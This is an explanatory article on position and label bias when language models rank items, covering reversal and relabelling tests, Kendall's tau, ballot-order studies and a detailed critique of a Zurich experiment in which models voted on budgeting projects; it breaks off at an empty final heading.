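# Position and identifier bias when language models rank items, and the reversal tests used to detect it

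## How language models are asked to rank, and how position and labels can interfere

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People now use these models to rank things, such as search results by relevance, job applicants by fit, and competing answers by quality. A model's ranking may be affected by factors unrelated to the items, although readers assume it reflects the items themselves. Position bias is a change in the model's ranking or choice caused by an item's position in the prompt. Identifier bias is a change caused by the label attached to an item (a number, letter or name), with content and position held fixed.

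Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, gave models a job posting and fifteen résumés, only one of which was a known match. They moved the match to different places in the list and kept the other fourteen in their original order. The models' success at finding the match varied with its place in the list, even for a commercial model with over 100 billion parameters. When models grade other models' answers, the verdict may also depend on which answer came first. Researchers have also used models as stand-ins for voters, as in a 2024 experiment in Zurich on 24 city projects, and have asked models to rank outcomes to learn what the models themselves prefer.

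That last use is the hardest to check. Testers can compare a search ranking with human judgements of relevance, and a hiring list with the recruiters' decisions, but they have no correct answer to compare with a model's stated preferences. Much of the evidence has to come from whether the ranking stays the same after changes that should not affect it. Testers also cannot assume that position bias has already been corrected. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that no tested correction eliminated it in a related task, sorting items into ordered categories.

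### Ranking prompts and their answers

A ranking prompt can be very short. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, illustrate the task with one much like this:

> Rank these passages by how well they answer the question "What are shrews?" Reply with the numbers only.
>
> (1) Cats catch shrews and other small animals.
> (2) A shrew is a small mammal that looks like a mole.
> (3) A shrew finds its prey with its nose.

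The best reply is 2, 3, 1. This is listwise ranking: the model sees the whole list in one prompt. In pairwise ranking it sees two items at a time and picks one, and the tester builds the full order from the wins. Pairwise prompts have only two positions to worry about, but they multiply quickly. Twenty-four items make 276 pairs, or 552 prompts if every pair appears in both orders. The listwise version needs one prompt, with 24 positions that could each carry an advantage. (A tester can also have the model score each item alone. List order then drops out, but so does any comparison between the items.)

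The reply above consists of numbers because they are convenient. Film titles are short enough to repeat, and *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) gives an example prompt that lists five films without labels. With longer items, labels can be close to unavoidable. The résumés in Du and Liu's main dataset average 1,214 tokens each, so repeating fifteen of them would take about 18,000 tokens. The models in that study answer with letters from A to O. To choose résumé B, a model has to produce the token "B", so any general tendency to produce that token makes the résumé more likely to be chosen.

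*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes two common ways to get a ranking from a language model. The model can write out the full sequence of candidate IDs, or it can generate a single token, and the tester sorts the candidates by the scores the model gave their IDs at that point. The second method is faster and cannot produce a list with missing or repeated IDs, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which Du and Liu treat as unavailable for closed commercial models. They also cite research in which the ID with the highest first-token score was often not the one the model named in its written answer. The size of a measured bias may therefore depend on which method is used.

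### Sampling and temperature

Run the shrew prompt twice and the replies may differ, with nothing in the prompt changed. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. This is sampling. Temperature is a setting that controls how far the draw can stray from the favourite. As Real Python explains it, the software divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

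P(token) = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

Suppose only the IDs "2" and "3" could be ranked first, with scores of 2 and 1. The model writes "2" about 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

Replies often vary even at temperature 0, which in theory removes chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. A provider's computers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks. The company sent 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, as tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is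 Not Determinism* (2026) recounts. After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. In the original test, the replies first diverged at around the 103rd token. A bare list of IDs ends well before that, so it is probably less likely to vary than an answer that follows lengthy reasoning.

Many testers cannot turn the temperature down. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if they set a temperature. Real Python adds that Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. With such models, testers can instead measure chance variation by sending exactly the same prompt several times and recording how much the ranking changes. This is the repeat baseline. Without it, a tester who reverses a list and gets a different ranking cannot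 tell how much of the difference would have appeared without the reversal.

Open models allow a cleaner way to rule out chance. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) read the rankings directly from the probabilities of the candidates' IDs instead of sampling, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking. The rankings still changed when they reordered the list, so chance could not be the cause.

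### Content, position, label and noise

Four things, then, can move an item up or down. It helps to write them as a sum:

score = content + position effect + label effect + noise

The content term is how strongly the model favours an item because of the item's content. It is the only one of the four terms that people mean by a model's preference among the items.

Du and Liu use a model similar to this sum. They treat the probability that a language model gives to a candidate's letter as the product of two factors, one for the letter and its position and one for the résumé. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Position and label share a factor because the letters in their standard list always run in order from A to O. The sum is a simplification because it assumes that a given position or label adds the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. Du and Liu note that a model may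 favour different letters in different positions.

Position can affect a ranking because, in most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the third résumé in light of the first two, but the first without any information from those after it. Many models also encode position in a way that weakens the link between two tokens as the distance between them grows, so a résumé at the end of a long list is only loosely connected to the job posting at the top. Labels can affect a ranking because training makes a model more likely to write some letters or numbers than others, regardless of which items they stand for.

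Language models show both primacy, which is favouring items near the start of a list, and recency, which is favouring items near the end. Du and Liu report that many models do better when the matching résumé is near the front. Bito and his co-authors found the reverse in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, where items in early positions reached the top five less often than items in later ones. The favoured position can also be somewhere between the two ends. *Ranked by Position* (2026) describes an experiment that moved one film through every position in a list while the other films stayed as they were. Films that were not relevant to the user ranked highest when placed a little before the middle, and lower when placed first or near the end.

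A flip is a pair on which the model picks a different item once the order is swapped. A low number of flips can mean either that the position bias is weak or that the items were far apart in content score. For example, suppose item X has a content score of 2.0, item Y has 1.5, and being listed first adds 0.8. X wins by 2.8 to 1.5 when it is first, and Y wins by 2.3 to 2.0 when Y is first, so the pair flips. If X's content score is 3.0 instead, X wins in both orders and the pair does not flip, even though being listed first still adds 0.8.

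The figures would be the same if the 0.8 belonged to the label "1" and the tester had renumbered the items after swapping them, so that the first item was always "1". The table below therefore has separate rows for reversals that move the labels with the items and reversals that don't. A reversal test repeats the ranking with the list in the opposite order and compares the two results. A swap test does this for two items. A relabelling test changes the items' identifiers but keeps their order, for example by reversing the IDs.

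| Check | Content | Position | Label | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat baseline | fixed | fixed | fixed | varies |
| Reversal or swap test, each item keeps its label | fixed | changes | fixed | varies |
| Reversal or swap test, list renumbered from the top | fixed | changes | changes | varies |
| Shuffling, each item keeps its label | fixed | changes at random | fixed | varies |
| Relabelling test | fixed | fixed | changes | varies |
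| Correlating ranks with IDs | differs from item to item | differs from item to item | differs from item to item | varies |

Noise varies in every row unless the tester reads the ranking from fixed probabilities, so the other checks all need to be compared with the repeat baseline. The last row differs from the rest because the tester changes nothing. It uses a correlation, usually Pearson's (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line), to compare different items within existing rankings. If the better projects happen to have lower numbers, even an unbiased model will produce a correlation.

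A reversal test cannot detect position bias that is symmetric about the middle of the list. In a list of 24 items, for example, reversal moves the 3rd item to 22nd place. If the two places in every such pair carry the same advantage, each item gets the same help in both runs and the ranking does not change. A model with a bias against the middle of the list and equal treatment of the two ends would therefore pass a reversal test, but shuffling the items would reveal the bias.

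### Kendall's tau

To compare two rankings of the same items, most of this research uses Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of items and ask whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. If they disagree on D pairs out of the n(n − 1)/2 that n items make, then

τ = 1 − 2D / [n(n − 1)/2]

Four items make six pairs. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D disagree about B and C but agree about the other five pairs, so τ = 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give τ = 1. Opposite rankings disagree on all six pairs, so τ = 1 − 12/6 = −1. A reversal test also gives −1 if the model returns each list in the order it received it. A τ of 0 means the rankings agree on exactly half the pairs, as two unrelated rankings do on average.

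Tau is easier to interpret as the share of pairs on which two rankings disagree, which is (1 − τ)/2. In their 2025 study, Bito, Ren and He had the open model Llama 3.3 70B rank films for a user, first from a list and then from the same list reversed. Tau averaged 0.67 for lists of ten films and 0.47 for lists of thirty. On average, then, the two rankings disagreed on seven or eight of 45 pairs in the short lists and about 115 of 435 in the long ones. Some of that disagreement may be chance, because the study sampled its rankings and its measures don't include how much they vary when the same list is ranked again in the same order. In their 2026 study, where chance played no part, tau between rankings of differently shuffled 25-item lists still averaged 0.58 to 0.70 across three small open models and two datasets.

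Tau counts every pair equally, so swapping first and second place changes it by the same amount as swapping 23rd and 24th. Two rankings can therefore have a high tau but different winners, which matters for voting and hiring.

### Order effects on ballots

These checks come from older research on people. Survey researchers have long known that the order of options can shift answers, and political scientists have studied whether the order of names on a ballot affects votes. California provides an unusually good test because its ballot order is randomized and then rotated. Since 1975, officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet at random before each statewide election and used the resulting order to list candidates in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom.

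Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, being listed first changed Democrats' vote share by 0.05 percentage points and Republicans' by −0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. In primaries, where the party label does not help voters tell the candidates apart, it added 1.89 points to Democrats' share of their party's vote and 2.16 to Republicans'. Candidates for the one nonpartisan office, superintendent of education, gained 1.95 points in general elections and 3.44 in primaries. In 7 of 59 primaries, the effect may have been larger than the winner's margin. Ho and Imai attribute the pattern to the effort of reading further down the ballot, which may lead voters who know little about the candidates to stop at the first acceptable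 name. They found little sign of a recency effect. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, have since found an advantage for first-listed candidates across more than 29,000 local elections in the state.

*Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* finds that voters who rank candidates are less sensitive to particular positions but still prone to "pattern ranking", in which the ballot's layout shapes the order they fill in. A model that answers 1, 2, 3, 4 straight down the list would be doing something similar.

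Ho and Imai also show that a single arrangement can easily mislead. An earlier study had reported that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 from being listed first rather than last on the ballot. But the share of registered Republicans, which was fixed before anyone voted, fell from one ballot place to the next in almost the same way as his vote. There was only one random draw, and the districts that listed Bush first happened to be more Republican. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the others together, the gain shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

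A model's ranking of a list shown in only one order is open to the same mistake, since the top item may have ranked first because of its place in the list or because it was the best. The problem is easier to address with a model than in an election, because a tester can give the model the same items again in the opposite order. A district votes once, with one ballot order, so Ho and Imai had to average over hundreds of candidates.

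## The Zurich voting experiment: reversing the project list and the project IDs

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects to fund with part of a city's budget. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich had two language models vote on 24 projects for Zurich and compared the outcomes with the votes of 180 students. They also reversed the project list and, in a separate run, the project IDs. Both changes altered the models' collective rankings, but the team reported no primacy effect.

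The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, both from 2023, so the results are dated. The design is still worth studying because it changes position and label in separate runs, and because other testers could easily leave the same gaps.

### The ballot and the voters

The students' votes came from an earlier experiment, which Yang, Hausladen and colleagues report in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*. In March 2023, 180 students from ETH and the University of Zurich voted on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 Swiss francs (CHF), with their pay linked to the outcome. The 24 projects include one for each combination of district (Nord, Süd, Ost or West), category (nature, culture or transportation) and cost (CHF 5,000 or CHF 10,000). Project #1 is a set of planting workshops in Oerlikon, and #24 would close a street called Langstrasse to cars.

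In the prompt, Yang and colleagues described the voter as a university student in Zurich and asked the models which projects the voter would personally like to see funded. They then gave a table of each project's ID, name, district, category and cost, and asked for votes written as "#" followed by the project's ID. They used four kinds of ballot. The main one, which they also used for the reversals, read "Select exactly 5 projects." The others let the voter approve any number of projects, distribute 10 points, or rank a top five.

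Each run had 180 simulated voters, to match the number of students. In some runs, the team gave each voter a persona built from one student's survey answers. The reversal runs appear to have used no personas. If so, all 180 voters in a run received the same prompt, and their ballots differed only because of random sampling.

The team measured how much two ballots differed with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. Two five-project ballots have a distance of 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 if they share four projects and 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 if they share three. At temperature 1, GPT-4's ballots had an average distance of 0.44, so a typical pair shared three or four projects.

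The individual ballots don't rank the projects, so the team's software built a ranking from them. It searched each reply for a "#" followed by a number, gave one vote to the project with that ID, and sorted the 24 projects by total votes. With 180 voters choosing five projects each, there are 900 votes, or an average of 37.5 per project. Each project's total is an estimate of how likely the model is to pick it from that particular list. More voters make the estimate more precise but don't reduce position bias, because every voter in the run sees the projects in the same order.

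Counting votes by ID also requires the model to copy the IDs correctly. On one ranked ballot reproduced in the paper, a LLaMA-2 voter numbered its own choices from 1 to 5. It listed an open-air bathing spot as #2 instead of #7, and the bike lanes on Seefeldstrasse as #5 instead of #17. The software would have credited those votes to footpath gardens and a different set of bike paths. This mistake was probably rare on the five-project ballots, since LLaMA-2 gave #4 no votes on the original list. But a tester who reverses IDs should check for it, because the misplaced votes go to projects with low numbers and would look like identifier bias even when the model had named the projects it was choosing.

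### What the two reversals did

The team ran the experiment with the project list in its original order, in reversed order, and in its original order with the project IDs reversed.

For LLaMA-2, reversing the order of the project list caused what the paper calls a "substantial reshuffling", with a tau of −0.2. The two rankings disagreed on about 60% of project pairs (166 of 276). Two unrelated rankings of 24 items would give a tau of −0.2 or lower about one time in twelve, so LLaMA-2's rankings before and after the reversal had no clear relation, and the minus sign is not good evidence that the model inverted its preferences. Reversing the IDs changed the ranking less, and two of LLaMA-2's top three projects stayed at the top.

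GPT-4's ranking was more stable when the project order was reversed, but reversing the IDs caused "a notable disturbance" and raised some of the projects it had ranked lowest. The team reports that tau fell for both models under both changes. LLaMA-2 appeared more sensitive to position, and GPT-4 to IDs.

It is not entirely clear which rankings the −0.2 compares. In the published version, the caption to these results describes the students' votes as the baseline. In the first version, from January 2024, Yang and colleagues describe the baseline as ordinary five-project voting, which suggests that they compared each model with itself. This second reading fits the word "reshuffling" much better, and the rest of this section assumes it. If the baseline were the students' votes, the −0.2 would mean very little, because LLaMA-2's ranking of the original list already had a tau of −0.04 with the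 students' ranking, and a change from −0.04 to −0.2 could easily be chance.

The shift was visible only in the vote totals, not in single ballots. Yang and colleagues write that each voter gave a convincing rationale, and the LLaMA-2 ballots they reproduce sound sensible. One voter, for example, wanted more night buses because students are often out late. The paper describes GPT-4's five-project ballots as simple selections without reasons, so the remark about rationales may apply mostly to LLaMA-2.

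### An order effect without a primacy effect

After reporting these shifts, the team writes that it did not observe the expected primacy effect. It bases this on the lack of a significant correlation between the projects' ranks and their IDs, which stood for their places in the list. This seems inconsistent with the paper's warning that list order influences the models' votes.

Both statements can be true, because a model can respond strongly to position without favouring the top of the list. Suppose a model ranks four projects only by their place in the list, putting the third project first, followed by the first, the fourth and the second. Given the list A, B, C, D, it returns C, A, D, B. Given D, C, B, A, it returns B, D, A, C, which is the reverse of its first ranking, so tau is −1. Yet the correlation between rank and place is zero in both runs, because the favoured places don't form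 a trend from top to bottom.

A real model would combine a pattern like this with a response to content. The reversal can show that a project's place in the list affected LLaMA-2's votes, but a single tau can't show which places gained votes. The team had the data to find out, by comparing how many votes each place received in the two orders. Instead they acknowledge that "a systematic understanding of how exactly the order shapes the preference" is missing.

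### The missing fourth list

Yang and colleagues say they tested both order and IDs to "disentangle" the two influences. They ran three lists, although separating the influences would normally take four, one for each combination of project order and numbering direction.

Which one is missing depends on a detail that the paper does not give, namely whether each project kept its ID when the list was reversed. The likeliest answer is yes, because the IDs were a column in the table, and reversing the rows of a table moves the whole row. On that assumption, the design looks like this:

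| | Numbers run from 1 down to 24 | Numbers run from 24 down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Projects in original order** | Original list: begins with #1 Planting Workshops, ends with #24 Car-free Langstrasse | Reversed IDs: begins with #24 Planting Workshops, ends with #1 Car-free Langstrasse |
| **Projects in reversed order** | Missing: would begin with #1 Car-free Langstrasse and end with #24 Planting Workshops | Reversed list: begins with #24 Car-free Langstrasse, ends with #1 Planting Workshops |

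Both of the altered lists count down from 24 to 1. Any comparison with the original list therefore changes the direction of the numbering as well as the thing the team wanted to test:

| Lists compared | Each project's place | Each project's ID | Direction of numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list and reversed IDs | same | changes | changes |
| Original list and reversed list | changes | same | changes |
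| Reversed IDs and reversed list | changes | changes | same (24 to 1) |
| Original list and missing list | changes | changes | same (1 to 24) |

If position and label effects simply add together, as in the sum in the previous section, the direction of numbering doesn't matter. The first comparison then isolates the label effect, and the second isolates the position effect. The tester could also calculate each project's score in the missing list by adding its score with reversed IDs to its score in the reversed list, then subtracting its score in the original list.

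But the direction of the numbering could well matter. Most numbered lists in a model's training data start at 1. Lists that count down are often rankings in which the best item comes last, and "#1" commonly means "top-ranked". A model may therefore be more likely to treat the numbers as information about quality when they count down. In that case, the countdown itself would cause some of the change in both altered runs. The missing list would help to separate these explanations, since it moves the projects but keeps the numbers running from 1 to 24. The team could also have compared its two altered lists with each other without collecting new votes.

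If the team instead renumbered the projects after reversing them, so that Car-free Langstrasse became #1, the reversed list would be the one in the bottom left of the first table. Every project's position and ID would then have changed together, and LLaMA-2's tau of −0.2 could come from position, from IDs, or from both.

The interpretation of GPT-4's results depends even more on whether the IDs stayed attached to their projects when the list was reversed. If they did, the IDs counted down in both altered runs, but GPT-4's results were badly disturbed in only one. The countdown alone can't explain that, so the likelier cause is that the projects had new IDs in that run. If the IDs were renumbered to follow the reversed list, they counted down only in the disturbed run. In the other run, every project had a new ID but the numbers ran in the usual direction, and GPT-4 performed fairly well.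 The disturbance would then look more like difficulty with descending IDs than a preference for particular numbers.

### Cost, district and category follow the numbering

Another problem with the list is that a project's ID is closely tied to its content. Projects 1 to 6 are all in Nord, 7 to 12 in Süd, 13 to 18 in Ost and 19 to 24 in West. Each district has two nature projects, then two culture projects, then two transportation projects. The cheaper project in each pair comes first, so odd-numbered projects cost CHF 5,000 and even-numbered ones cost CHF 10,000.

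Yang and colleagues report that LLaMA-2 tended to choose cheaper projects than the students did. In their project-by-project comparison, LLaMA-2 gave more votes than the students to eight of the twelve cheap projects, but to only two of the twelve expensive ones. On the original list, though, a preference for cheap projects looks exactly like a preference for odd numbers, and also like a habit of choosing the first of two similar rows.

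The reversals could have shown whether LLaMA-2 favored these projects because they were cheap, had odd IDs or came first in each pair. Reversing the IDs subtracts each one from 25, so the cheap projects get even numbers. Continued votes for the cheap projects would then have ruled out odd numbers as the reason, while a shift to the expensive ones would have ruled out cost. Reversing the list puts the expensive project first in each pair, which would test the effect of position in the same way. The paper does not report how votes split by cost in the altered runs. Cost is still the most natural explanation, especially as the table states it for every project, but the original list alone can't establish it.

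The same kind of check might explain GPT-4's trouble with reversed IDs. Four cheap transportation projects, #5, #11, #17 and #23, gained by far the most votes from GPT-4 relative to the students. Reversing the IDs gives those numbers to the projects that were originally #20, #14, #8 and #2. All four are expensive nature projects, and on the original list GPT-4 gave each of them at least 50% fewer votes than the students did, with none for #20. If GPT-4 kept writing the same four numbers, or if the software counted some ballots under the old IDs, low-ranked projects would rise, as the team saw. This is speculation, but the team released its data, and anyone who has the ballots can check whether those four projects rose.

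This doesn't undermine the comparison between runs, because the same 24 projects appear each time, so a change in the overall ranking can't come from a change in their content. It is harder to infer a preference or a position effect from a single list. For example, Nord projects are always at the top of the original list, so a model with a primacy effect would appear to favour Nord.

### Whether chance could explain the changes

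The team does not report a repeat baseline for the reversals, which would have required a second set of 180 ballots on the original list. The rankings from the two sets would certainly have differed somewhat. If each voter has a 20% chance of picking a project, the project should get 36 of 180 votes on average, but sampling will often move that total by about five in either direction, so projects with similar totals will swap places from run to run. GPT-4 gave no votes to five of the 24 projects on the original list, so their order at the bottom of the ranking depends on how the software breaks ties.

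The temperature experiments are a rough substitute for a repeat run. Yang and colleagues had both models vote on the projects at temperatures from 0 to 2. For each model, the ranking at temperature 1 agreed with the rankings at 0.5 and 1.5 with a tau above 0.8. Each ranking came from a fresh set of ballots, so the differences reflect both sampling noise and any effect of temperature. Two runs at the same temperature would presumably agree about as well. A tau of 0.8 means that two rankings disagree on 10% of pairs, whereas LLaMA-2's rankings before and after the reversal disagreed on 60%.

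The different ballots offer a second comparison. LLaMA-2's rankings from the four kinds of ballot had an average tau of about 0.45 with one another, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.81 for the students. LLaMA-2's ranking therefore stayed recognisably similar when the voting rules changed, even with the usual sampling noise, but not when the list was reversed. This makes chance a poor explanation for LLaMA-2's result. Chance is harder to rule out for the smaller changes, such as GPT-4's response to the reversed list, where a proper baseline would have been most useful.

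Setting the temperature to 0 made LLaMA-2's ballots identical, but GPT-4's still varied. Yang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's software might handle temperature differently. Another possible cause is the batch-size effect that Thinking Machines later described.

The students had no reversal test either, since they voted on only one version of the list. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models were more sensitive to order than people are, which the team lists as a limitation. It also complicates the comparison between GPT-4's rankings and the students', which had a tau of 0.39 without personas and 0.54 with them. GPT-4 and the students were given the projects in the same order, so some of that agreement could come from a shared response to the list, though the ballot studies described earlier suggest that such effects in people are usually a few percentage points at most.

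### Later studies of models as voters

Other researchers have since run much larger voting simulations, mostly to answer different questions. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 306 elections, based on US national elections and on participatory budgeting in the Swiss town of Aarau. They found that the models' choices were less consistent with people's on complex ballots than on simple ones. They mainly compared ballot types, information about each voter and counting methods, rather than the order of the options. The journal version, *Generative AI voting*, appeared in February 2026, but its models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) are no newer than those in Zurich.

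Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, tested two more recent models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3. They gave each model lists of 39 to 183 projects from real votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw and asked it to pick out the most popular ones. The models' selections were close to random, varied a great deal over 20 runs, and got worse when the prompt included the previous year's winners. The Zurich reversals lacked this kind of repetition, but the researchers here used it to average out noise and do not report changing the order or the IDs. Position bias may have contributed to the poor results, since the lists were as long as 183 projects.

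In the researchers' better method, the model sees one new project at a time and estimates how many votes it will get, and the researchers then sort the projects by those estimates. With suitable examples from earlier votes in the prompt, the models did about as well as standard machine-learning methods. List order can't affect a method that scores items one at a time, although the order of the earlier examples might still have an effect.

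Voting by ID is still common. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), another study of participatory budgeting, uses a prompt in which community members vote "by specifying the project IDs". Identifier bias could affect those votes in the same way as in Zurich.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Zurich reversals with current models, so there is no good evidence on whether newer models would rank the 24 projects more consistently. Running all four lists twice, with 180 voters each time, would take only 1,440 short prompts. Comparing the two runs of each list would also provide the missing baseline, which is how much the rankings change when the list stays the same.

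## Testing whether rankings correlate with IDs

To look for a primacy effect, Yang and colleagues computed Pearson's r between the projects' ranks and their IDs in each run. This coefficient is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. If the ranks and the IDs both run from 1 to n without ties, the formula simplifies to

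r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an item's rank and its ID. Suppose a model ranks four items in the order #2, #1, #3, #4. Items 1 and 2 are each one place away from their number, so the sum of d² is 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If rank 1 is the best, a positive r means that low-numbered items did well. On a list numbered from the top, that could reflect primacy, a liking for low numbers, or better items near the top.

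The significance test asks how often an r at least this far from zero would turn up if ranks and IDs were unrelated. It converts r into t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) and looks up the probability, p, in the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. An appendix to the Zurich paper gives these results:

| Ranking | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.100 | 0.642 |
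| GPT-4, original list | 0.013 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4, reversed IDs | −0.089 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4, reversed list | −0.020 | 0.926 |
| LLaMA-2, original list | −0.092 | 0.668 |
| LLaMA-2, reversed IDs | 0.189 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-2, reversed list | 0.331 | 0.114 |

None of the seven correlations is significant. The signs in the altered runs are also hard to interpret, because the paper does not specify whether "ID" means a project's original number or the number shown to the model. With reversed IDs, the planting workshops were listed first as #24, but their original number was 1. LLaMA-2's correlation of 0.189 therefore suggests a preference for projects near the top of the list if the team used original numbers, and for those near the bottom if it used the displayed ones.

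The 0.331 coefficient is similarly ambiguous. It suggests mild recency bias if each project kept its number when the list was reversed, because the low numbers were then at the bottom. It suggests mild primacy bias if the team renumbered the reversed list and used the new numbers.

### What 24 projects can show

With 24 projects, the correlation r has to be above about 0.40 or below −0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. Many real effects would be smaller than that. If the true correlation were 0.3, projects in the top half of the list would rank about 3.6 places higher on average than those in the bottom half, a gap that could easily change which projects get funded. A test with 24 projects would detect that correlation only about 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common target, would take about 85 projects.

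The 95% confidence interval for LLaMA-2's correlation of 0.331 runs from about −0.08 to 0.65, so the data are compatible with both no trend and a strong one. Even GPT-4's correlation of 0.013 has an interval from about −0.39 to 0.41. These null results are only weak evidence that the models were unbiased.

Adding simulated voters wouldn't help much, because the sample size in this test is the number of projects, which stays at 24 however many voters there are. Most of the scatter that hides a position trend comes from real differences in how highly the model rates each project, and measuring the vote totals more precisely doesn't remove those differences.

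### Biases that the correlation misses

Because r measures only a straight-line trend, it can miss some biases even in a larger list. Each of the first four rankings below has a correlation of exactly zero with the IDs, even though the bias behind it is easy to describe.

| What drives the ranking of eight items | Ranking, best to worst | r |
|---|---|---|
| Items near both ends do best | 1, 8, 7, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
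| Items near the middle do best | 5, 4, 3, 6, 2, 7, 8, 1 | 0 |
| Every odd number beats every even number | 7, 1, 5, 3, 8, 4, 2, 6 | 0 |
| Number 7 always wins, and the rest are in no particular order | 7, 3, 2, 8, 1, 5, 4, 6 | 0 |
| The better items happen to have lower numbers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 |

I chose these orders to make r exactly zero, but the test is nearly as blind in general.

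With 24 items, a model that ranked every odd-numbered item above every even-numbered one would have an average r of only about 0.06, and so would a model that always put #7 first. A tester who suspects a particular pattern can test for it directly, for example by comparing the average ranks of odd- and even-numbered items. In Zurich, that comparison would still be ambiguous because the odd-numbered projects were also the cheap ones.

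The last row shows the opposite error, a perfect correlation from an unbiased model. Content can also hide a real bias. If a model would rank the projects near the bottom of the list higher on content alone, but also favours items near the top, the two trends can cancel and leave r at zero.

### Separating the two trends with a reversed list

A second run with the list reversed can separate a content trend from a position trend, as long as each item keeps its ID. The content trend has the same sign in both runs, because the IDs stay with the items. The position trend changes sign, because low IDs move from the top of the list to the bottom. If the two simply add together, then

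r(original) = content trend + position trend

r(reversed) = content trend − position trend

Half the sum of the two coefficients gives the content trend, and half the difference gives the position trend. If the content trend is −0.3 and the position trend is 0.3, the original list gives r = 0, which looks unbiased, but the reversed list gives r = −0.6. Half the sum is then −0.3 and half the difference is 0.3, which recovers both trends.

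For LLaMA-2, the coefficients of −0.092 and 0.331 give a content trend of 0.12 and a position trend of −0.21, a lean towards the bottom of the list. If the team instead renumbered the reversed list and used the displayed numbers, the position trend is 0.12, a lean towards the top. Both position trends are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4's position trend is within 0.02 of zero under either numbering.

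The half-difference can be much more precise than a single coefficient, because comparing each project with itself largely cancels out its appeal. With 24 items and no real trend, a single r is typically about 0.21 from zero. If the rankings from the two orders correlate at 0.8, the half-difference is typically only about 0.07 from zero, so a position trend of 0.13 would be significant. GPT-4's ranking changed less under list reversal than LLaMA-2's, so its near-zero half-difference is better evidence against a straight-line position effect than its coefficient of 0.013 on the original list. The half-difference still can't rule out the patterns in the first four rows of the table.

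### A correlation of −0.94 that hid a bias

Correlations between the two orders can also mislead. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an error of this kind in its first version. Kirin had trained a small network, rather than prompting a language model, to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. The network took as input the internal activity of an open language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, as that model processed each reply. Its score was positive if it favoured the first reply and negative if it favoured the second.

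The first version reported 95.2% accuracy, but in that test the preferred reply always came first. Kirin had checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap correlated at −0.94, which Kirin took as a sign that the evaluator was working properly.

A correlation of −1 between scores in the two orders doesn't rule out position bias. Suppose three pairs of replies have content scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the evaluator adds 1.26 in favour of whichever reply comes first. The scores are 2.26, 1.76 and 0.76 in one order, and 0.26, 0.76 and 1.76 after the swap. Their correlation is exactly −1, but all six scores are positive, so the evaluator picks the first reply every time. The correlation misses this bias because adding a constant to every score doesn't change Pearson's r.

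When Kirin reran the evaluator on all 8,552 test pairs, its accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, it favoured the first reply in both orders. Kirin then split each pair's two scores into half their difference, which depends on content, and half their sum, which depends on order. The order part averaged 1.26. The content part alone identified the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs, better than chance but far below the original claim.

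A rise and fall in the offset also explained why, over five rounds of training, accuracy with the preferred reply first climbed from about 83% to 95% and then dropped to about 63%. Accuracy averaged over both orders stayed between 63.7% and 65.3%. The first version had attributed the peak to a well-timed learning schedule.

### Estimating the position effect directly

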